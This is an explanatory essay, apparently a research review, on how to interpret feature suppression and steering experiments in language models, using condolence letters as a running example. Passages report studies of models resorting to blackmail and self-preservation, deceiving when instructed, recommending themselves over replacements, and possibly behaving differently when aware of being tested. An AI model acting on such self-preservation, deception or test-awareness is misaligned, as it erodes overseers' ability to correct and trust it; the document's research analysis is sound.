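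Raters who don't know the conditions would score each letter for warmth, personal voice and analytical framing, and judge separately whether it works as a letter of condolence. They would first need practice on letters with known differences. Jisun's panel of six volunteers picked the intended answer in only 23 of 42 practice comparisons of warmth, close to chance, so the panel could not determine whether steering had changed anything people notice. The analysis would also need to account for length. In Gemma, one of Jisun's ablations cut answers from 100 words to 66, and most of the drop in GPT-4o's ratings of understanding disappeared after adjusting for length.

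Language models could rate more letters than people can, but they also make errors. *Centered Ablation* (2026) removed the direction for one emotion while a model wrote stories. Its judge recognised the intended emotion in only 57 to 93 percent of stories written without the edit, depending on the emotion. When Presa and de Oliveira amplified a random feature, their judges labelled six of seven incoherent texts as expressing "confusion". The judges in a condolence test should therefore have "incoherent" as an option. *Centered Ablation* also checked that the edit didn't damage stories about other emotions or answers to ordinary requests. In the condolence test, letters of congratulation should stay warm if the researchers suppressed only features related to grief.

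A good random control may change the wording of nearly every letter without changing its style. Jalal-Kamali found a direction in Llama 3.3 70B for asking a clarifying question instead of answering. Removing it reduced the number of replies that asked clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the text of more than 80 percent of the replies but had little effect on how many asked clarifying questions, with counts of 19 and 23.

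Measurements of analytical features need a similar safeguard, because the words of an analytical letter will activate those features whatever made the letter analytical. Researchers should measure the features once at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and again while the edited and unedited models process the same finished letter.

Suppose raters judged 5 percent of the unsteered letters, 8 percent of the random controls and 50 percent of the suppressed letters to be mainly analytical, and most of the letters still worked as condolences. These invented results would support the hypothesis. The researchers would then repeat the suppression while holding the analytical features at their unsteered values. If the share of analytical letters fell from 50 percent to about 10 percent, the extra activation of those features was responsible, which means recruitment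 or release.

If it stayed at 50, a fallback or a loss of emotional words would be more likely, although the analytical style might also depend on features that the researchers had failed to identify. The shared memory would help to distinguish a fallback from a loss of words. If the letter still includes the story in its usual place but in flatter words, the model has mainly lost vocabulary. If the model replaces the story with general remarks about grief, like those it writes when nothing in the request calls for warmth, it has more probably fallen back on its default.

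## Recovery and change of strategy in the course of an answer

Later layers can compensate for an ablation within a single forward pass, before the model outputs its next token. Writing a letter or a solution takes hundreds or thousands of passes, and each pass takes the text written so far as input. Compensation can therefore also build up gradually through the text.

### How text gets around an edit

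Suppose researchers edit the residual stream at every token, after layer 33 of an 80-layer model. The edit does not reach the first 33 layers, which process every word the model writes. If the answer has drifted off topic, those layers can represent the mismatch between question and answer as well as they would in an unedited model. The later layers receive both this information and the edit.

Even a small chance that an edited model will correct itself at each sentence adds up over a long answer. If that chance is 1 percent (an invented figure), the chance of at least one correction over 20 sentences is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Once written, the correction stays in the context and influences every later token.

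Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, showed that the text of a chain of reasoning can by itself influence a model's answer. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. For 40 questions on which the hint worked, they took a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted increasingly long portions of it under the same question with the hint removed. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the portions got longer, and the increase was usually gradual.

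They also deleted sentences from models' reasoning and let the models continue. The deleted content often came back, so they counted how many deletions it took to stop an idea from returning. In a scenario where models resort to blackmail, statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, while statements laying out a plan were harder to remove. These experiments edited the text, not the model's internal activity, so they show only that text can carry an influence forward and that models regenerate missing steps.

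### Recovery from an added distraction

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied how models recover from an edit to their activations while the edit continues. They asked five chat models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability. As each model answered, they added the direction of an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature to its activations at every token. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that first attempts at an answer would average about 30 out of 100.

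In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability while a feature for body positions was boosted. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying. Then the model wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again with a mostly sensible explanation of probability, although it included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

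The judge counted a new attempt only when the model explicitly wrote that it was starting over. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers. In about half of those, the last attempt scored higher than the first, which gives the headline rate of 3.8 percent. None of the models started over in the 7,892 answers generated without steering.

The four smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B and the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2) each recovered in under 1 percent of answers. Size may be the reason, but the models also differ in architecture and training, and McKenzie and colleagues do not claim to separate these factors.

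The 3.8 percent rate depends heavily on the set-up. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 partly because recovery was clearer there, although the features came from a dictionary trained on layer 50. Recovery was most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated one, since weaker steering caused little drift and stronger steering led to repetition. Recovery does not seem to depend on sparse autoencoders, however, because directions derived from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6 percent.

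The rate also leaves out answers that drifted back to the topic without comment. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to catch these, but it was unreliable. The answers it rated 8 or more out of 10 for recovery averaged 3.3 from a human rater.

### What starts the correction and what sustains it

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model starts over because it detects the steering. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered answers and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the beginning of its own answer. The unsteered model started over in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, depending on the length of the excerpt, and about 95 percent of its corrections improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model started over in only 2 to 3 percent of answers to the same questions, and about half of those corrections improved the answer.

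Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, so the model doesn't need to detect the edit itself. Steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

The other control concerned what happens after the correction, when the model stays on topic although the steering continues. Perhaps it does so simply because the recent text is on topic. For 447 episodes of recovery, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text, scored for relevance:

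| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with nothing before it | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| What the model wrote after correcting itself | 54.5 |

An on-topic passage of matching length produced a little under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues consider the rest the main thing to explain, and suggest that the wording of the correction may help more than ordinary on-topic text, or that internal mechanisms may also contribute. Selection could also explain some of the rest. They count an episode as recovery only if the last attempt beat the first, which selects the text in the bottom row for success but not the continuations in the middle row.

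Instructions can make recovery more common. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised repeated attempts from 7.4 to 31.7 percent and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made it start over more often, but did not increase the share of corrections that improved the answer.

### The 26 features and the remaining 75 percent

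McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to recovery. They paired each question with its proper answer or with the answer to a different question, and picked 26 features whose activity differed between the two. They then repeated the steering experiment with these features set to zero:

| Features ablated | Answers | Repeated attempts | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
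| None | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 selected features | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random sets of 26, matched in activity | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Repeated attempts fell by 25 percent, and the random control makes general disturbance an unlikely cause. The evidence from 20 new questions is weaker. With all 26 features ablated, successful recoveries fell from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, or from about 12 answers to 9 out of roughly 240 each. That is a reduction of about 24 percent. The paper reports a reduction of 30 to 45 percent on these questions, but that range fits only the two subsets of features that McKenzie and colleagues ablated separately.

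Three quarters of the repeated attempts survived the ablation of the 26 features. The ablation leaves the off-topic words in the text, and the layers below it process them as before. Since off-topic text is enough to set off a correction in an unsteered model, many corrections may never have depended on those features. In that case, they survived because of redundancy, not because the model found another way to correct itself.

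The search may also have missed features that matter, because it compared right answers with mismatched ones rather than moments just before a correction with other moments. Only 14 of the 26 features were significantly more active on the mismatched answers. Their labels range from hesitation markers to document formatting.

Recruitment is also possible, meaning that other features may have become more active once the 26 were off. McKenzie and colleagues did not report how other features responded to the ablation, so we cannot use the 75 percent figure to distinguish recruitment from redundancy.

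Even the missing 25 percent is ambiguous, because the ablation may have stopped models from announcing corrections but not from making them. If models had often returned to the topic silently, their average first-attempt score should have risen. It rose from 26.3 to 27.4, but the random ablations raised it to 27.1, so there is little evidence of frequent silent corrections.

### From distraction to suppression

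In all of these experiments, the researchers added something the task did not need. The model still had all its features for explaining probability and only had to override the addition. Suppression removes something the task may need, and the resulting text may not look wrong. A description of body positions plainly fails to answer a question about probability, but a dry letter of condolence still fits the request, so nothing in it would prompt the model to start again.

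To extend the finding to suppression, researchers would have to suppress a task's own features throughout the answer and show that the behaviour weakens at first and returns later, more often than after random suppression. The suppressed features would have to stay low when the behaviour returns, because otherwise the edit may not have kept them suppressed. Researchers would also need to show that the text already written contributes to the return, for instance by replacing the weakened opening with a neutral one and checking whether the behaviour then returns less often.

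### Suppressing a reasoning strategy

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are a natural place to look for such effects. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, found features that induce particular strategies in such models. One induces multi-perspective verification, in which the model checks a conclusion by a different method or on specific cases. In a preliminary test, they subtracted this feature's direction at every token while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B worked on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics:

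| Measure | Unsteered | Feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications per answer | 13 | 9 |
| Length of reasoning (tokens) | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Accuracy | 0.4667 | 0.4333 |

Verifications fell by about 30 percent and answer length by 14 percent. Part of the drop in verifications comes from the shorter answers, which leave less room for checking. Per thousand tokens, verifications fell from about 0.93 to 0.75, or roughly 19 percent.

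The accuracies correspond to 14 and 13 correct answers out of 30, a net loss of one. Fang and colleagues suggest that constant suppression may remove steps that are sometimes useful. That is plausible, but a difference of one problem is too small to support it. With 30 problems and an accuracy near 45 percent, each score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the result is equally compatible with a sizeable loss of accuracy and with a small gain. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured differences of typically 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. Researchers would need about 3,500 independent answers in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true drop of 3.3 points.

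### Whether other strategies took its place

Fang and colleagues did not measure this. They defined four other strategies (restating the problem, planning, backtracking and reasoning from hypotheses) but reported only the three figures above for this test. They also did not suppress a random feature for comparison.

The set-up narrows down where compensation could have happened. The dictionary describes the model's last layer, so no later layer could respond to the edit. Apart from rescaling, subtracting a fixed direction there lowers the scores of some words and raises those of others in the same proportions at every token. Any compensation must therefore have happened through the text the model wrote. For example, if the edit made "another approach" less likely, the model could still have introduced the same check in different words.

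Experiments with banned words suggest that models can work around a block in the course of an answer. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and several dozen similar words in two small reasoning models. On grade-school arithmetic, almost all of the larger model's answers that had included checking still included it under the ban. In one answer, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding" and then went back to the problem. Yu and colleagues used a language model to classify the answers. They also blocked words rather than features, so the checking itself was never suppressed. Its survival shows that the model can phrase a check in other ways, but not that it switched to a different strategy.

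Other features may account for the nine verifications that remained in Fang and colleagues' test. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in the same model. They found a direction that induces it, but the model also backtracked when that direction was absent, and they suspect that several directions contribute. If verification works the same way, suppressing one feature leaves the others in place. They also found that adding random noise made the model write "Wait" more often, while its output seemed to stay coherent. An increase in backtracking after suppression would therefore be weak evidence of compensation without a random control.

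A proper test would count every strategy in each answer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the sentences of reasoning chains into six kinds, including deduction, backtracking and expressions of uncertainty. This is the right sort of record, but the paper reports the kinds as shares of the text. Researchers would also need the number of steps, because shares alone can mislead. Suppose an answer has 13 verifications and 27 other steps. If verifications fall to 9 and nothing else changes, the other steps rise from 67.5 to 75 percent of the total, even though the model has added none.

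Researchers who count how often a model revises its earlier steps would need to check the accuracy of the judge that labels the revisions. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared two language-model judges with human experts on 60 sentences of mathematical reasoning from before and after a round of training. According to the experts, the share of sentences that revised an earlier step rose from 1.3 to 15.9 percent. One judge's labels gave a similar result, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 percent.

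## What a substitution shows about what was removed

Suppose researchers suppress a model's features for grief, and its letters of condolence turn from personal to analytical. A tempting argument runs as follows:

1. The researchers suppressed features that represent a personal style.
2. The model's style changed from personal to analytical.
3. Therefore, those features produced the personal style.
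4. Therefore, analysis is the model's second route to writing such a letter.

Step 1 relies on labels, which can be wrong. Step 3 assumes that other edits of the same size would not have had the same effect, and that the edit only removed something. Step 4 assumes that the suppression strengthened the analytical style, although that style may just be the model's default. Step 2 is the only observation, and it depends on a judge who can tell analysis from damaged prose.

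### Labels that name the wrong concept

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, compared the automatic labels of features in Llama 3.1 8B with what the features did. One feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Given the opening "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", the unedited model went on to write about a coffin. When the feature was strongly suppressed, the model avoided the word "coffin" and used related ones such as "casket".

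When suppressing a feature labeled "coffee" leads a model to mention caskets, the substitution suggests that the label is wrong. The feature promotes a piece of a word, and suppressing it does not remove the model's plan to mention a burial.

Another feature, in layer 18, had almost the same label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", and the label was accurate. With this feature suppressed, a sentence about a drink at a Swedish breakfast praised an unnamed health product instead of describing Arabica coffee. The two labels don't show that this feature represents a topic while the other represents a string of letters.

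Ronge and colleagues describe other errors, such as a feature for exposure to hazards that also responds to exposure in photography. They picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such errors are, and some abstract features, including one for regret and mourning, behaved as labelled. The errors do suggest testing a feature on texts that fit its label but not a rival label, and on texts that fit the rival but not the label. For a grief feature, these could be condolence letters that avoid words like "grief" and "loss", and an insurance report that mentions losses often but expresses no feeling.

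An accurate description of the information in a feature doesn't show that the model uses that information. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, ablating the features that only the probe relied on had little effect on the model's answers. But it moved the probe's reading nearly five times as far as ablating the features that both the probe and the model relied on.

The answers that did change could also be misread. The model had been instructed to deceive, and ablating 16 features tied to truth and deception changed 90 of its 800 answers, 86 from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, so the ablation did not bring back honest answers overall. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the ablated features had been supplying evidence for "True". A researcher who looked only at false statements that the model had called true would have seen lies turn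 into correct answers, and might have concluded that the ablation had removed the deception and let the model answer honestly.

### Random features that also remove the answer

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on general disturbance. Birardi and Paulo gave Gemma-2-2B two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their features came from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the MLP layers. They suppressed the features linked to the original answer and amplified those linked to another, to see whether the model would switch from Austin to, say, Sacramento. In the control runs, they did the same with an equal number of random features from the same layers.

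| Subject of the questions | Original answer lost: chosen features | Original answer lost: random features | New answer given: chosen features | New answer given: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

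In three of the four subjects, the random features removed the original answer more often than the chosen ones did. Losing the original answer is therefore very weak evidence of which features the researchers removed. Getting one particular new answer is much stronger evidence, since random features almost never produced it. Birardi and Paulo tuned the strength for each swap, and for the chosen features they also tuned which groups to use. With this tuning, the chosen features succeeded in 19 to 78 percent of swaps, depending on the subject, and the random ones in at most 8 percent.

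The labels mattered as well. For the Dallas question, people had sorted 22 features into named groups. With these groups, the swap to Austin worked from 38 of the 49 other states, but it worked from none after the researchers shuffled the labels among the same features.

In these runs, however, Birardi and Paulo amplified features by a factor of 20 as well as suppressing others, and some of the damage from random features may come from the amplification. The amplification also explains why the new answer appeared. The appearance of a new style is harder to explain when researchers only suppress features, because nothing in the edit is meant to favour that style.

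Disturbance can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the target. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested a commercial tool that turns a request such as "be more empathetic" into a set of feature edits. They applied 14 such requests while two Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects:

| Model | Accuracy when the request is in the prompt | Accuracy with feature edits | Coherence when the request is in the prompt (out of 5) | Coherence with feature edits |
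|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 46% | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 73% | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The prompts asked for the same behaviours without doing this damage, so the edits are the likely cause. Part of the fall in accuracy is due to formatting, since Sprejer and colleagues counted any response without a properly marked answer as wrong. The tool was also meant to add behaviours, and suppression may do less damage. Still, if a model's reasoning has deteriorated this much, it is hard to treat its new style as a strategy.

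### Edits that add a signal

Some experiments described as suppression reverse a feature's sign instead of removing the feature. Ronge and colleagues multiplied a feature's activation by a coefficient and added the result to the original activation, so a coefficient of −1 would have ablated the feature. They used −20 on the coffin feature, which left it at −19 times its original value. Birardi and Paulo added −2 times each feature's contribution, which turns +1 into −1. In both experiments, later layers receive an inverted signal, and the new output may be a response to it.

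An edit can also raise the supposed substitute directly. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) approximates the effect of a small edit on a later feature as the strength of the edit times the overlap between the edited direction and the direction the later feature responds to. If the overlap between a grief direction and an analytical one is −0.3, subtracting 8 units of grief raises the analytical reading by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4.

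If the grief feature's activation was 3, zero ablation would have raised the analytical reading by only 0.9, which reflects a real opposition between the two in the unedited model. The other 1.5 of the 2.4 increase comes from pushing the grief feature below zero. A researcher who recorded only the total might mistake all of it for the model's own compensation.

Duan measured side effects of this kind for 300 features in each of four models, by adding a small amount of each feature's direction and recording what changed later on. Simple statistics partly predicted the side effects, such as how close other directions are to the feature's own and how often it is active alongside other features. But the best predictor differed from model to model. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to have few side effects had steadier effects and disturbed fewer other features. In Llama 3.1 8B, they disturbed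 fewer features, but their effects were no steadier. There seems to be no general rule for finding a feature that researchers can suppress without affecting anything else.

### A second route or the default register

Even if the suppressed features did produce the personal style, the model may not be using the analytical style to compensate for their loss. On the academic questions that Sprejer and colleagues used, the judge scored unsteered answers 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5 for being analytical and only 1.0 to 1.1 for being emotional. If an emotional edit wears off on such a question, the answer will become analytical again even without compensation.

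Shared features cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the score of the personal style and 1 to that of the analytical style, and the model uses whichever style scores higher:

| | Personal style | Analytical style | Style of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 4 | 2.5 | Personal |
| After suppression | 1 | 1.5 | Analytical |

The intervention weakens both styles, but it weakens the personal one more, so the letter becomes analytical. A researcher following Step 4 would wrongly describe this as the model turning to analysis.

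### Claims of experience after suppressing deception features

These weaknesses all bear on one of the most discussed suppression results. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own act of focusing and to avoid abstract, third-person explanations. They then asked whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment, while steering features whose labels mention deception or role play. In each trial they picked two to four of these features at random and either suppressed or amplified all of them. The model claimed to be conscious in 96 percent of the 50 trials with suppression and 16 percent of the 50 with amplification.

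Berg and colleagues argue that suppression revealed something the features had masked. If the model's claims of experience were role play, amplifying the role-play features should have made the claims more common, but it made them rarer. They write that this result, taken at face value, implies that models may be "roleplaying their denials of experience". They add that the same edits affected honesty on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model gave truthful answers 44 percent of the time with suppression and 20 percent with amplification.

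Alternatively, the edit and the prompt together may have produced the claims. Berg and colleagues steered by adding a multiple of each feature, so the negative settings can push a feature past zero. A reversed "deception" signal could then favour plain affirmation whatever the model would otherwise have reported. They did not run the same test with unrelated features. Each trial selected at random from deception and role-play features only, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one of them but doesn't rule out that a general disturbance to the model caused it.

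The prompt may also have contributed, because it forbids the kind of abstract explanation that a typical denial gives, in which the model says it is a program that processes text. One affirmative answer, "Focus on the present state. Yes.", repeats the prompt almost word for word. The denials under amplification share a theme of fakery. In one, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness". Amplifying deception features may simply have made the model write about fakery, and so deny having experiences by describing itself as a fake.

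Berg and colleagues tried the same edits after three other prompts: one about the history of Rome, one about consciousness as a concept, and one with no preparation. The model never claimed experience in 20 trials of each prompt. This counts against a simple bias towards saying "yes", which should have appeared in these trials too. It also counts against the simplest version of unmasking, in which the model is always disposed to claim experience and the deception features hide that disposition. The data are still consistent with a version in which the model has this disposition only while it attends to itself.

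The TruthfulQA result is weaker than it looks because it compares suppression with amplification. The difference could come entirely from amplified deception features making the model less truthful. A model's accuracy about popular misconceptions is also a poor guide to its accuracy about its own states.

Suppression may also have weakened the model's trained habit of denying consciousness. To test this, Berg and colleagues applied the edits to requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. With suppression, average ratings stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the edit did not weaken trained restraints in general. It may still have weakened the disclaimers about consciousness, which could be much easier to change than a refusal to write about violence.

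The experiment shows that the edit strongly affects what the model claims under this prompt, but not whether it unmasked the claims or produced them. Researchers could investigate this further by using zero ablation, editing matched unrelated features, and asking a reversed question, such as whether the model lacks experience at that moment. Even if the edit unmasked the claims, they might not be true. Berg and colleagues say they do not conclude from this evidence that current models are conscious, and they note that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role play. Suppressing role-play features would not remove such imitation.

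### A self-preservation score that hardly moved

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation score is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends itself both times.

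Models that notice they are being tested might behave better than usual, which would make the scores too low. To check this, the team suppressed a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated (a direction in the model's activity, not a sparse autoencoder feature). They also steered the opposite way, to increase awareness:

| Model | Steering | Self-preservation score | Outputs that mention being tested |
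|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | None | 56.7% | 0.8% |
| | Less awareness | 56.2% | 0.7% |
| | More awareness | 39.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | None | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| | Less awareness | 22.4% | 0.6% |
| | More awareness | 27.0% | 1.3% |

Suppression left the Nemotron score almost unchanged. This could mean that awareness of being tested has no influence on the score. It could also mean that awareness does keep the score low, but the model compensated for the suppressed representation of it by using another.

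A better explanation is that there was very little awareness to remove. Only 0.8 percent of Nemotron's outputs mentioned a test. Each scenario has two outputs, so mentions appeared in at most 1.6 percent of scenarios, and removing all stated awareness could have moved the score by at most 1.6 points. The score already varied by 1.2 points between runs. Nemotron might have been aware of the test without mentioning it, but the rate of mentions barely changed, so there is no sign that the edit removed this awareness.

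The effect of increasing awareness is weak evidence against full independence. The score fell by 16.8 points, while mentions of a test rose by 4.4 points, which could account for a fall of at most 8.8. Unspoken awareness or disturbance from the edit may explain the rest. A model that chose at random would recommend itself in both roles 25 percent of the time, so any edit that makes choices more random will lower a score of 56.7.

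In the Qwen model, steering in either direction lowered the score towards 25 percent, as simply disrupting the model would. But the unsteered score has a standard deviation of almost 15 points between runs, so these differences may be noise.

Migliarini and colleagues reasonably conclude that they found no evidence that awareness of being tested distorted the scores. To show that the model compensated, they would have needed to find another representation of being tested that grew stronger during the suppression. A model with more awareness to remove would also make a better test. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned being tested in 9.4 percent of its outputs, but the researchers could not steer its internal activity.

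### How much a change of style should shift one's view

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far a substitution should move a careful reader. Return to the condolence letters, and suppose there are three possible explanations:

- Specific route: the features produced the personal style, and the model carried on without them.
- General disturbance: almost any edit of that size would have changed the style.
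- Wrong label: the features have a specific effect, but they represent something else, such as certain words.

Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, each with a probability of one third. Suppose also that a shift to analytical writing has a probability of 0.6 if the specific route is right, 0.5 under general disturbance and 0.4 if the label is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1. The starting probabilities cancel because they are equal, so the specific route gets 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.40.

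Next, the researchers suppress matched random features and the letters stay personal. This clean control has a likelihood of 0.9 under the specific route, 0.2 under general disturbance and 0.8 under a wrong label. The products are 0.36, 0.067 and 0.213, which add up to 0.64, so the specific route rises to 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.56. Finally, suppose the features pass a check of their label, with likelihoods of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2:

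| Evidence so far | Specific route | General disturbance | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The style shifts | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Random features do not shift it | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| The label passes its check | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The change of style is the most striking part of the experiment, but it does the least to distinguish the three explanations. It raises the probability of the specific route only from 0.33 to 0.40, because all three explanations predicted it about equally well. The random control nearly rules out general disturbance but makes a wrong label more probable, since a mislabelled feature can still have a specific effect.

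Even a probability of 0.79 applies only to step 3 of the argument, "the model carried on without them." The model could have done this by using a second route or by falling back to the default register, and none of the three pieces of evidence distinguishes these. If the two are equally likely, the probability of a second route is only about 0.4.

### Tests that separate the explanations

An easy first test is to lower the features to 75, 50, 25 and 0 percent of their natural activation, and then below zero. If the features support the personal style, that style should weaken gradually while the letters remain coherent and scores on unrelated tasks hold steady. If the analytical style appears only below zero, an inverted signal is the more likely cause. A gradual response isn't enough to show that there is a second route, because Ahmad and colleagues found that ordinary couplings between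 components also respond gradually.

Random controls need careful design. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a good example in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They identified features that were active both when a language model answered a question directly and when it answered after written reasoning. Ablating these shared features lowered the probability of the answer. The probability hardly changed when they instead ablated the same number of other active features, or sets chosen to make the edit equally large.

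However, ablating the same number of the most strongly active features did slightly more damage than ablating the shared ones, so activation strength may explain much of the shared features' effect. The amount of overlap was also a poor guide to its importance, since cases with above-average overlap were only 8 percent more likely to show an above-average effect than the rest of the data would suggest. For the condolence letters, the controls should therefore include random features that are as strongly active as the grief features. Random directions are too weak a control, given the damage that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen saw from feature directions.

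Joint suppression tests whether researchers have found all the features that matter. Wang and colleagues ablated the shared features together with an equal number of extra ones, and the extra features added almost nothing to the effect. But they drew the extra features at random from those already active in the intact model, so they would have missed a backup that becomes active only after the ablation. Researchers who suspect recruitment have to look for newly active features in the edited model and add them to the suppressed set.

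Restoring a feature is informative only if something else stays changed, since removing the whole edit brings back the original letter. For example, researchers could suppress the whole group of grief features and restore one at a time. If restoring a single feature brings back the personal style while the others stay suppressed, that feature helps cause the style. Researchers could also remove the edit halfway through a letter. If the rest of the letter stays analytical, the text already written is sustaining the analytical style, since the features are no longer suppressed.

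To show that analysis is a second route, researchers have to measure the supposed substitute, the analytical features, and then intervene on it. They need to intervene because the measurement can shift a lot while the answers hardly change, as it did for Tiwari and colleagues. Holding the analytical features at their earlier values can show whether they had changed, but suppressing them completely can't, as with route B in the earlier toy case.

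Repeating the experiment with a second autoencoder helps show whether the result depends on the particular dictionary. The researchers should select the new features by the same procedure as before rather than by matching labels, because two features with the same label can do different things. If suppressing the new features causes the same change of style, the result probably reflects the model. If it doesn't, the new features may have missed part of the concept, or suppressing the old ones may have disturbed something else. Random controls for each dictionary can help distinguish these explanations. Agreement between the dictionaries is weak evidence that the labels are correct if the same automatic method produced both sets.
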